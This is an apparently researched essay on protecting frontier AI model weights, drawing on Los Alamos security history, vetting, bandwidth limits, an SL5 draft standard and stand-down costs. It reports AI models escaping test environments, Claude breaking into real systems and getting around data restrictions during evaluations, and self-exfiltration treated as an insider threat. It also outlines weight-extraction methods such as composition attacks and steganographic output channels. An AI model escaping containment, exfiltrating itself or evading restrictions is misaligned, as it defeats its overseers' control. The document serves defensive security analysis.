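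The main objection to the draft comes from Thiergart and colleagues themselves, who call private vetting "inherently limited" and doubt that it can be good enough without the government's help. They also have no settled standard for screening people who are not US citizens as thoroughly as those who are. Because the industry employs so many foreign researchers, that gap could affect a large part of the staff. An investigator who telephones a candidate's former landlord in Shenzhen, for example, may learn nothing reliable and could alert the Chinese authorities.

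State law limits the remaining measures. The draft lists California's privacy and reporting rules and Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, as possible obstacles to monitoring. California also does not enforce most agreements that bar departing employees from joining a competitor. Post-employment restrictions could therefore keep someone who had custody of model weights from disclosing secrets, but probably not from working for a competitor.

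### Recent espionage cases and what companies do

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). AI companies had already begun to hire their own counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs.

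| Company | Counterintelligence hires, 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. If all 56 people Anthropic hired were still there in the autumn, the company had about one of them for every 95 employees. Hiring such people also lets a company do its own investigations, which California makes difficult to buy from outside.

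*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of what staff hired from the intelligence agencies do at AI developers. Anthropic has recruited from the agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own employees. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented spaces. Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more such applications. A basic identity check is cheap and lawful, and it could stop some of these applicants before anyone has to judge their loyalty.

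An employee can also pass every check and turn to theft later. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and in 2022 began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He pasted text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Because he began copying years after he was hired, better vetting at the start might have found nothing, and closer monitoring of what left his laptop had a better chance of catching him.

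Federal agents arrested an OpenAI employee from Saudi Arabia in a case that became public on 13 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Ma reports that the device was in a conference room. Prosecutors say the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and the arrest came days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son had already left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*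 (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

If the allegations are true, the case supports closer checks on foreign contacts, since a level 3 duty to report is meant to reveal ties such as those to a royal family and a military official. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have applied to the engineer. Controls on the weights would not protect research ideas and plans from a microphone in a meeting room.

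Screening also tends not to cover a company's leaders. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with someone whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that, and Ma reports that Nvidia's board did not think anyone had compromised company secrets. NPR reported on 23 November that the company had reinstated him. Whether or not the suspicion is true, a junior security officer is in no position to question a founder's friendships. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that companies should give others a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. A company could have its security chief report suspicions about executives directly to the board, and apply the same foreign-contact rules to directors and founders as to the engineers who handle the weights.

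## Removing portable media and confining model weights

Besides screening for people who might steal, Los Alamos made theft harder for everyone, including people who had passed every check, by getting rid of most of the disks and drives that held secrets. It also no longer had to label, count or search for those disks. The same approach suits model weights, which are useful only inside powerful computers, so hardly any employee needs a personal copy. But Los Alamos moved the secrets on its disks to a network in which auditors later found serious weaknesses.

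### What Los Alamos did with its disks

For years each technical division at Los Alamos ran its own vaults and classified computers and kept its own lists of classified items. Programmes in scattered buildings shared material, so staff often carried disks around the site and handed them to one another. NNSA security officials told GAO that these handovers made the items hard to track.

After Los Alamos reported disks missing in 2004, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham halted all use of classified removable media across the department's nuclear sites, according to *LANL Prepares to Reopen*, a campaign group's bulletin from that year. Such a ban could not last while people needed the disks for their work.

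In the longer term, the laboratory removed the need for portable media. Staff uploaded the contents of disks to the classified computer network, then destroyed the disks or archived them permanently. Technicians removed the functions that let classified computers create or copy portable media, and new machines came without those functions.

The new contractor's managers listed the resulting cut in "accountable" items, which the laboratory had to track individually, among their achievements since June 2006. But GAO says the number of items peaked at 87,000 in 2003 and that the reductions began that year, so the University of California may deserve part of the credit.

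About 65 percent of the remaining accountable media went into one "super vault-type room", where security professionals controlled access. They also printed, scanned, faxed and mailed classified documents there, so fewer people and machines handled secrets elsewhere. Control over printing mattered because the subcontractor in the 2006 case had taken out paper as well as a USB drive. Guards also randomly searched more people leaving secure areas.

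Los Alamos estimated that it still had 6,500 pieces of classified media and about nine million classified documents that its rules did not require it to track individually.

### What auditors found on the network

Laboratory officials pointed out to GAO that security incidents had fallen between fiscal year 2006 and June 2007. GAO replied in its January 2008 report that the period was too short to show a trend. The number of disks had also been falling since 2003, so many of the 57 incidents GAO counted happened during that decline.

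Officials acknowledged that moving data from disks to a network replaced a physical risk with a cyber risk. A senior official said Los Alamos minimised the cyber risk by protecting the network and controlling access to it. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) tested how well the laboratory did this, examining five systems on the network that were critical to nuclear weapons work. The classified network had more than 3,900 computers and devices and about 3,800 users, and was kept separate from the laboratory's other systems.

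The auditors' tests found numerous vulnerabilities that the laboratory's tests had missed. Users had access to more than they needed for their jobs. Los Alamos did not always manage passwords securely, so a malicious insider might have guessed a colleague's. It did not log some kinds of activity, and its encryption did not always meet NNSA policy.

The laboratory also did not mark the classification of individual files on the network or keep an inventory of them, so it did not know how many classified documents the network held, or of what kinds. When it kept secrets on disks, it could at least notice a missing disk, but the only sign that a file has been copied is a record of the copying. An organisation can safely stop counting disks only if its network limits which files each user can open and records what they do with them.

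The network was expensive too. Annual spending on it rose from about $20 million to $80 million between fiscal years 2001 and 2008. The total was $433 million in 2009 dollars, of which the core security programme received $45 million, about a tenth. The laboratory said its security funding was inadequate in the last two of those years, while the NNSA said it had based its allocations on available resources and its evaluation of the risks.

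In January 2009, the NNSA's local office confirmed that the contractor had carried out every action in the Secretary of Energy's order after the 2006 case. GAO still found significant weaknesses in the network during its audit, which ran from November 2008 to July 2009. It put the details in a classified version of its report, so outsiders cannot judge how easily a spy could have exploited the weaknesses.

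The case for removing portable media rests mostly on the copying methods it blocks. A computer that cannot write to portable media would have prevented both Wen Ho Lee's method and the USB copying in 2006, but nobody has shown that fewer secrets leaked after the reform.

### Applying the idea to model weights

An AI developer has a simpler inventory than Los Alamos did, with a fairly small number of very large files to protect instead of millions of documents. But the number of copies can grow quickly. A training run saves intermediate versions, engineers make compressed versions that cost less to run, and a popular model is stored on many machines at once. A version saved shortly before the end of training may be almost as valuable as the finished model. The developer needs a current list of all these copies, which the Los Alamos network lacked for its files.

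| Control | How it applies to weights | Nearest equivalent at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| No local copies | Staff send requests to a model on a server; their own computers never hold the weights | Classified computers that cannot write to disks |
| Few storage sites | The weights exist only at a short list of locations | The super vault-type room |
| Limited outbound bandwidth | Hardware restricts how much data can leave each second | Searches of people leaving secure areas |
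| Two-person approval | No one can copy or move the weights alone | Security staff, not users, in charge of stored media |
| Approved code only | Machines that hold weights run only tested and signed programs | Removal of copying functions from computers |
| Encryption outside the chip | The weights are readable only inside the chip that uses them | None |

Allowing a machine to run only approved code protects against an intruder who has already gained access to it. After colleagues test an engineer's program, the company adds a cryptographic signature to it. The machine checks for this signature before running any program, so it rejects one that the intruder brings in to copy the weights.

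Keeping the weights encrypted outside the chip protects them from the server that contains it. Ordinarily, whoever controls a server can read the memory of its AI chips. In Thiergart and colleagues' proposed design, the chip first proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer embedded in it, and reports which firmware it started with. The sender checks both before sending any data, and the weights arrive encrypted. The chip then blocks the server from its memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation, and encrypts the result before restoring the server's access.

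A dishonest server might still extract the weights by requesting permitted calculations in a harmful order. For example, multiplying a table of weights by a list with a one in one position and zeros elsewhere returns one column of the table. Repeating this for each position returns the whole table, although every step is an ordinary multiplication. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest chips that accept only approved sequences of operations, or programs that combine many operations into one block that testers have checked for leaks.

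### How long the weights take to leave

A limit on outbound bandwidth uses the size of the weights against the thief. The time needed to copy a model is:

time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits per second

For example, a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, occupies two terabytes. The size, rates and number of tokens in this example are illustrative and do not describe any particular company.

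| Outbound rate | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 32 megabits per second, or one million tokens per second at four bytes each | 5.8 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

A thief could copy a model's weights in one evening at a gigabit per second, but would need six months at a megabit per second. The slower speed gives the security team more time to notice the theft. Rivals may also have caught up by the time it finishes, since Epoch AI measured an average lead of four months.

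The thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, which makes the copy a quarter of the size and cuts the 185 days to 46, usually with some loss of quality. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing. It should also account for the number of sites that hold the model. If ten sites can each send one megabit per second, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a tenth of the weights from each and finish the full-size copy in under 19 days.

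The middle row of the table is difficult for a company that sells access to its models. A service that sends out a million tokens a second needs 32 megabits per second for its answers. An intruder who controlled the machines that write the answers could send two terabytes of weights through the same channel in less than six days. Customers would notice if their answers turned into gibberish, so a careful thief would hide the data in the choice of words. If each token concealed a single bit, the theft would again take 185 days. Monitoring the answers therefore helps, but a limit on outgoing data that is high enough for a large product does little by itself.

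A limit of one megabit per second allows about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens per second. That might suit a research group, but not millions of customers. Bandwidth limits are therefore much better at protecting a model used internally than one sold widely. No limit stops distillation, in which someone trains another model on answers that the company meant to send.

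### The SL5 network

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would put training, research and internal use of the most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. No part of this network would be open to the public, so a company could not serve customers from it.

The network could include several data centres and offices. Data sent between them would pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the data. All the equipment would be kept in shielded rooms without wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and at least two authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone was inside.

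The weight enclaves are smaller, stricter areas within this network. Work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training or running the model, happens in the enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run. Experiments written by AI models run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments where code can start without a full human review. This division makes sense because research needs many quick trials, and most of them can use a model's answers without access to its weights.

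Hardware would limit the flow of data out of each enclave, so the limit would hold even if nobody detected an intruder. Thiergart and colleagues do not propose a specific limit, which each company would set to suit its model and the attackers it expects. They say the method assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave, and that a company would otherwise need other controls.

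A company could make better use of a small allowance for outgoing data by moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, summarising results before sending them out, or removing the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. If reasoning made up nine tenths of the tokens, removing it would raise the number of copies in the example from 600 to 6,000. The protected model could also send out only a plan for an experiment and leave the detailed work to weaker models outside the enclave.

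The draft also covers incoming data, which the laboratories' media reform hardly addressed. The company would hold outside data in a separate staging area while automated tools scanned it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate AI models, and people would review what the tools flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing method reliably detects such material when a skilled attacker has written it. An intruder who cannot connect to an air-gapped model may therefore still be able to tamper with it through the data the company brings in.

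### The return of the portable drive

Under the strictest published plan for protecting weights, each weight enclave would have to fit in one building, and no network could link two enclaves directly. If a company wanted to send more data than the bandwidth limit allowed, such as a complete model, someone would have to carry it on encrypted physical media, which can hold two terabytes on a drive small enough for a shirt pocket. The plan therefore depends on the kind of portable media that Los Alamos spent years trying to eliminate.

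The risk is smaller than at Los Alamos if the company makes few such transfers. A register of ten drives is far easier to keep accurate than one of 87,000 items, and managers can check every drive before and after each journey. Encryption also prevents anyone without the key from reading a lost drive.

But the key then needs as much protection as the weights. A typical encryption key is 256 bits long and would cross a one-megabit connection in about a quarter of a millisecond, so a bandwidth limit cannot stop it from leaving. The draft proposes keeping keys in protected hardware and requiring two people to approve critical operations. When an operation involves weights, at least one of the two must come from the most thoroughly vetted group. A company should also send drives and keys with different couriers, so that one corrupt courier cannot take both.

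### What stands in the way

Training across several sites is the hardest technical problem. Developers sometimes want to combine the computing power of distant data centres, which must then regularly exchange updates to the model. If each site in the example had to send out two terabytes of updates just once a day, it would need a connection of 185 megabits per second, 185 times the one-megabit limit. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may be infeasible under their rules. Their one alternative, which is speculative, is for couriers to carry the updates between sites every day. That might work for some methods of training, but drives would then leave the sites daily instead of occasionally.

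Computing suppliers are a second difficulty, because the SL5 draft's escort rule would apply to the technicians who maintain rented machines. A cloud company might accept escorts in a building dedicated to one customer, but probably not in one shared by thousands. If weights stayed encrypted whenever they were outside the chip, a developer would not have to trust the supplier as much. Current chips do not protect weights well enough for this, because memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the server's main processor, and chip makers generally do not promise that their chips will withstand an attacker with physical access.

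Researchers would also lose some freedom. Many work by typing a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying again. The draft forbids this inside the enclaves, where code must be tested and signed before it runs. The restrictions would heavily burden people who study what happens inside a model, including those trying to make it safer. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token, a full record of one token would be 3.2 megabytes and take about 26 seconds to transfer out at one megabit per second. These researchers would have to do their analysis inside the enclave with tools that others had approved in advance. A company could reduce the burden by letting them develop their methods on less sensitive models first.

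The commercial obstacle is that the public cannot use the SL5 network, so a developer that kept its best model there would have to earn its money from weaker ones. It could move a model off the network to sell it, but the model would then have only the protection of the ordinary commercial system. That is acceptable for an older model, but with a new one that could help automate AI research, the developer would have to give up either the sales or much of the protection.

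### What developers say they do

Anthropic has adopted a version of the bandwidth limit. In May 2025, when it applied its stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4, it described more than 100 security controls. They included two-person approval for access to weights, a list of approved programs that restricts what staff computers can run, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The company called the bandwidth limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would struggle to finish copying a model before being noticed.

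Anthropic's policy at that time did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or employees whom a foreign state had compromised. A low enough bandwidth limit would slow them too, but they might know how to change it. That is a good reason to enforce the limit in hardware that no single employee can adjust.

OpenAI described a similar mix of controls in 2024. It stored weights where only its research systems could reach them over private connections, limited those systems to approved internet addresses, and required more than one person to approve sensitive access. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had moved much of its proprietary technology onto offline computers and blocked unapproved internet connections.

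Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google bases some of its own decisions on whether other developers take similar precautions.

These accounts show that the main ideas have already reached the companies, but not how well the controls work. The developers describe their own systems and do not give the bandwidth limits, so outsiders cannot do the calculation in the example above. A company could publish, without revealing how its defences work, the shortest time needed to copy a protected model out through its network. An auditor could test that figure by trying to send out a dummy file of the same size.

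OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal tests, which is a reason to check such claims. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat and expect many of the same defences to work against it. A bandwidth limit is especially useful here because it works even if no one recognises what the model is trying to do.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

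In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories could use it. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would help review how the laboratories used the model.

The weights arrived that May. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, based on a visit in January 2026, describes OpenAI representatives carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The laboratory accepted this highly valuable software on portable media two decades after its campaign against them. The delivery closely resembled the transfers that the SL5 draft allows, although it is not publicly known whether OpenAI encrypted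 the drives or what happened to them afterwards.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by 28 August Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3 there. Scientists use the model from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT. The system has no connection to the wider internet, sits at a government site and has no paying public users, which probably makes it the closest publicly known system to a weight enclave. It also shows that people will use a model under these conditions. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly staff came to depend on it.

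When Venado moved to the secure network, several research projects lost access to it. That was one of the main reasons the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. A frontier developer that isolated its best model would also have to choose between turning some users away and paying for a second system.

The laboratory also still keeps some of its own secrets on physical media. Grider showed Vox's reporter a library of magnetic tapes that hold nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network. A robot fetches and reads them. The trouble in the early 2000s came from thousands of items passing from hand to hand. A tape that only a robot handles, inside a guarded building, is much harder to lose than a disk in an office drawer, so the library conflicts less with the earlier reform than it seems to.

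The government's precautions protected only the copy of o3 at Los Alamos. OpenAI still had the original weights and was selling access to the model through its ordinary commercial systems. Armed guards for one copy add little if another copy is easier to steal. They make more sense as protection for the laboratory, which had to be sure that nobody tampered with the software on its way to a computer holding nuclear secrets.

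## Stopping work to fix security

A stand-down is a temporary halt to work, used when permanent precautions, such as confining model weights, seem to have failed. Los Alamos tried one on a very large scale in 2004. AI developers stopped parts of their work in 2026, but no publicly known stoppage was a response to stolen weights.

### The stand-down of 2004

On 7 July 2004 staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. The director, Peter Nanos, halted all work with classified removable media on 15 July and nearly all other work on 16 July. The disks were only part of his reason. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had risen from 81 in fiscal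 year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004, according to laboratory figures in GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

Over the next few days, managers and the NNSA's local office divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level, which determined how soon it could restart.

| Risk level | Activities | Examples | Share approved to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
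| 1, low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | 75 percent by 31 July 2004; all by 18 August |
| 2, moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial work | 83 percent by 25 October; all by 16 December |
| 3, high | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified removable media | 21 percent by 25 October; 47 percent by 16 December; 78 percent by 3 February 2005 |

For low-risk work, supervisors met with each employee individually, and staff completed assigned reading and training. Teams doing riskier work had to assess their own activity and then satisfy a board of senior laboratory managers and NNSA officials. The most hazardous activities also went through an independent review. Both the director and the NNSA's local manager had to approve every restart above the lowest risk level, and the deputy energy secretary had to approve any that involved classified removable media.

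The laboratory made exceptions for urgent work, which continued under special NNSA supervision. It shipped a fuel assembly to France, for example, because officials said postponing it could have caused a delay of several years and cost $1 billion. Scientists who could not do their usual work wrote papers, made plans and caught up on low-risk projects they had put off.

The teams found 3,477 safety and security problems, 430 of which they had to fix before restarting work. Most work was back to normal by February 2005, which is why news reports at the time described a seven-month shutdown. The stand-down officially ended on 27 May, when the last few activities no longer needed special oversight. These included explosive tests that had continued under supervision.

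By then the laboratory knew that no disks were missing. Nanos told a House subcommittee that two employees had skipped the inventory and falsified the inventory sheet to show two disks that did not exist, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos laboratory shutdown cost up to $367 million*. The laboratory fired both employees.

### What it cost and who paid

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million. The NNSA estimated no more than $370 million. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate and that nobody could determine the true cost, because the laboratory had no accounting code for time spent on the stand-down.

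To estimate its labour costs, Los Alamos had managers guess what share of their staff's time normally went to work at each risk level, and it counted that share as a cost until work at that level resumed. The NNSA could not check the guesses, so it counted all of a unit's labour costs until the last of the unit's activities resumed. GAO illustrated the difference with an imaginary unit that costs $10,000 a day and spends 40 percent of its time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk and 10 percent on high-risk.

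| Stage of the restart | Daily cost, laboratory's method | Daily cost, NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has resumed | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work has resumed | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk and moderate-risk work have resumed | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The laboratory's total was too low, partly because it left out administrators who had returned to work but were supporting activities that were still suspended. Including them would have raised the total to about $155 million. The NNSA said its own figure was too high. Neither total covered the cost of fixing the 3,047 remaining problems or of later delays to programmes. In March 2006, according to GAO, the NNSA told Los Alamos and six other contractor-run sites to set up separate cost codes for any future stand-down.

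Nuclear weapons programmes were disrupted most, because they did more of the hazardous work. The final design review for refurbishing the W76, a submarine warhead, took place three months late. A plan to make plutonium cores for the W88 had to fit 12 months of production into ten. The stoppage also affected other sites. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, which must be replaced regularly in every nuclear weapon, because Los Alamos could not supply a component. Delays to a planned plant for dismantling plutonium cores cost an estimated $14 million. Programme managers said almost all programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005, mostly by cutting the time they had set aside for analysing tests and dealing with surprises.

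The government paid for nearly all of the stand-down. GAO thought it reasonable to reimburse the University of California, because Los Alamos's contract allowed stand-downs for serious safety and security problems and NNSA officials had taken part in every key decision. In April 2005 the NNSA gave notice that it would refuse to pay $14.3 million, of which $8 million was pay for the first two days and $6.3 million was subcontractors' claims and other extra costs. That was between 4 and 12 percent of the total, depending on the estimate, and the two sides were still negotiating in November. Jerry Paul, the NNSA's second-ranking official, called the length of the stand-down "noteworthy for its efficiency", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005). Representative Greg Walden thought it outrageous that taxpayers would bear the cost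 when the university had failed to do its job.

A narrower stoppage cost the department's other sites much less. On 23 July 2004 the deputy energy secretary ordered every site in the department to stop using accountable classified removable media until it had counted them and made sure they were secure. Sites other than Los Alamos reported spending $13.2 million on this. Most of the figures were estimates that GAO could not verify, but even a total several times higher would be well below the lowest estimate for Los Alamos alone.

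### What the stand-down fixed

The stand-down improved control of the disks more than anything else. Los Alamos destroyed about 15,000 pieces of classified media and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 libraries, where specialists counted them every day. These changes made it much more likely that someone would notice a false entry like the one that caused the alarm.

The stand-down did less to change how people behaved. Laboratory officials told GAO that staff knew the rules well enough but had long regarded safety precautions as too cumbersome and not really necessary. In June 2005, a month after the stand-down ended, two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them waited seven weeks to tell managers, despite having been hospitalized. The new system did not catch the subcontractor who took classified papers and a USB drive home in 2006, because it counted registered disks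 and could not detect an unregistered copy.

The 2006 breach shows that a laboratory can stop work for months, find thousands of faults and still miss a simple way of taking secrets out. The stand-down may have prevented other breaches, but the incident counts from those years are too unreliable to tell. The NNSA's local manager and the laboratory had earlier discussed a series of smaller stoppages at individual facilities, but they had not agreed on a plan by July 2004. Smaller stoppages would have let managers test a fix in one building before imposing it on the others.

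### What a company could stop

At Los Alamos, the government kept paying salaries, and the university risked having to pay only a small part of the cost. At a private AI developer, shareholders would bear most of the cost, and customers would lose a service they rely on. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. The NNSA's upper limit for the cost of the entire Los Alamos stand-down is less than three and a half days of that revenue. At that rate, OpenAI would lose about $34 billion if it stopped serving customers for as long as the stand-down lasted, and many of them would probably not come back.

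A developer would rarely need to stop everything, because research, internal use and customer service are separate activities with different costs.

Stopping research loses no revenue at first, and a company can use some of the idle computers to serve customers. The main loss is time. A developer with a four-month lead over its rivals would lose a quarter of that lead in a month. Stopping makes sense when an intruder may have access to the computers used for training, or when investigators do not yet know who has copied an unreleased model.

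Stopping internal use of a model slows down every employee who works with it, possibly including the engineers investigating the theft. The company can reduce the slowdown by giving employees an older model. It has good reason to stop internal use if it suspects an insider, or if the model itself has been breaking into systems.

Stopping service to customers costs the most and often achieves the least, because it has no effect on a copy of the weights that has already been stolen. It is worth doing if an intruder is still copying the weights from the machines that serve customers and the company has no other way to shut the intruder out. Even then, the company might only need to withdraw one model or serve customers from other sites. When Anthropic suspended service in June 2026, for instance, it withdrew two models.

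Speed matters more at an AI developer than it did at Los Alamos, because a thief with a fast connection could copy a model in one evening. The first step should therefore be to cut outgoing connections from the affected machines automatically. Managers can then decide who needs to stop work, and many people could continue inside the isolated network.

### The partial stoppages of 2026

Anthropic came closest to a stand-down over the security of its weights in April 2026. It had concluded that its new Mythos models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the risk was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features.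 Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. The company cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that held weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

This stoppage was orderly, with a clear purpose and a test for ending it. But Anthropic chose when to begin, kept selling its existing products, and was not responding to a known theft. A company that discovers a theft has to investigate and repair its systems at the same time, without knowing whether the thief still has access.

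On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic responded two days later by starting to check records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, because a test environment run by the security firm Irregular mistakenly had internet access.

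Anthropic restarted its internal tests after building a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. It also paused the riskier parts of its model training for several weeks. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some tasks were still awaiting review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing some training and releases but that neither was stopping.

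Anthropic added another restriction in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and found ways around restrictions on data. The company considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The danger here came from what the model did to other people's websites, so cutting the connection removed it, and the tests could continue offline. After a theft of weights, the same measure would prevent further copying but would not recover the stolen copy.

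The fourth case concerns research on breaking encryption. VandeHei left open whether every company had paused this work as the government asked, but *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report whose sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had. Anthropic had been holding off since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for the most sensitive research and to see significant findings first.

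This pause was meant to avoid producing a result that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It did not fix any weakness in the companies' security, so there is no finished repair to show that work can safely resume. No one has said publicly what would end the pause. A stand-down over stolen weights would have a clearer end, because work could resume once investigators knew how the thief got in and engineers had closed that route.

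In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is good for mathematics, which anyone can work out independently, but much weaker for a particular set of model weights, because a rival that fails to steal them must spend time and money training its own.

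### When rivals keep working

A company that stops research to fix its security bears the loss from the delay, while rivals catch up. Counting only the effect on its lead, a developer that is four months ahead gains from a one-month stoppage only if the stoppage lowers the chance of a theft by at least 25 percentage points. For a ten-day stoppage, the threshold is about eight points. Most of the other harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that considers only its own position will stop less often than the public would want.

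The incentive also affects employees. If reporting a missing copy could halt a service that earns $110 million a day, an employee who notices one missing has a strong reason to delay the report and check again the next day. Staff at Los Alamos tried to hide problems when far less revenue was at stake.

Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy that if a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security, the company would pause training until that security was in place. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were advancing quickly.

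Kaplan's point is reasonable for a long halt to all training. It applies less to a week spent finding out how weights leaked, since a company that carries on may lose its next model in the same way. Anthropic's conduct supports the distinction, because it moved engineers to security and paused tests after it had dropped the promise. But dropping the promise removed a written condition that outsiders could hold the company to. Even a promise in a framework published under California's SB 53 would be a weak substitute, because the maximum fine for breaking it is far less than a day of OpenAI's revenue and a company can rewrite its framework.

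If all the leading developers stopped together, none would lose ground to the others. In its August post, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development as soon as possible. The word "lawful" is important because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal, whatever the companies' motive.

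On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will need to prove an actual agreement, because executives can express the same opinion without having agreed on anything. But even a weak case can make company lawyers cautious, and a joint stoppage would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than speeches are.

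Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for the security measures that matter most after a theft. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A developer that finds an intruder can therefore warn its rivals how the intruder got in, and each can decide for itself whether to shut down its affected systems. An agreement among all of them to stop training for a month would be much riskier legally. An informal request from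 officials may not protect them, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal government approval does not make an illegal agreement lawful. A public order under a statute would be safer, but Congress has not passed a statute that provides for a security stand-down.

### What a workable version needs

A company should write down in advance what triggers a stoppage. Good triggers would be an unexplained transfer of data from machines that hold model weights, a copy of the weights that staff cannot find, or evidence that someone has taken over an account with access. The response should depend on the trigger, because many alarms will be false. If one alarm in 20 is real and every alarm stops all customer service for a day, OpenAI would lose about $2.2 billion in revenue for every real theft it caught. If every alarm instead isolates a group of research machines for a day, at an assumed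 cost of $1 million, the cost per real theft caught would be $20 million. An automatic system can isolate the machines at once, while the security chief and chief executive decide whether the evidence justifies a wider shutdown.

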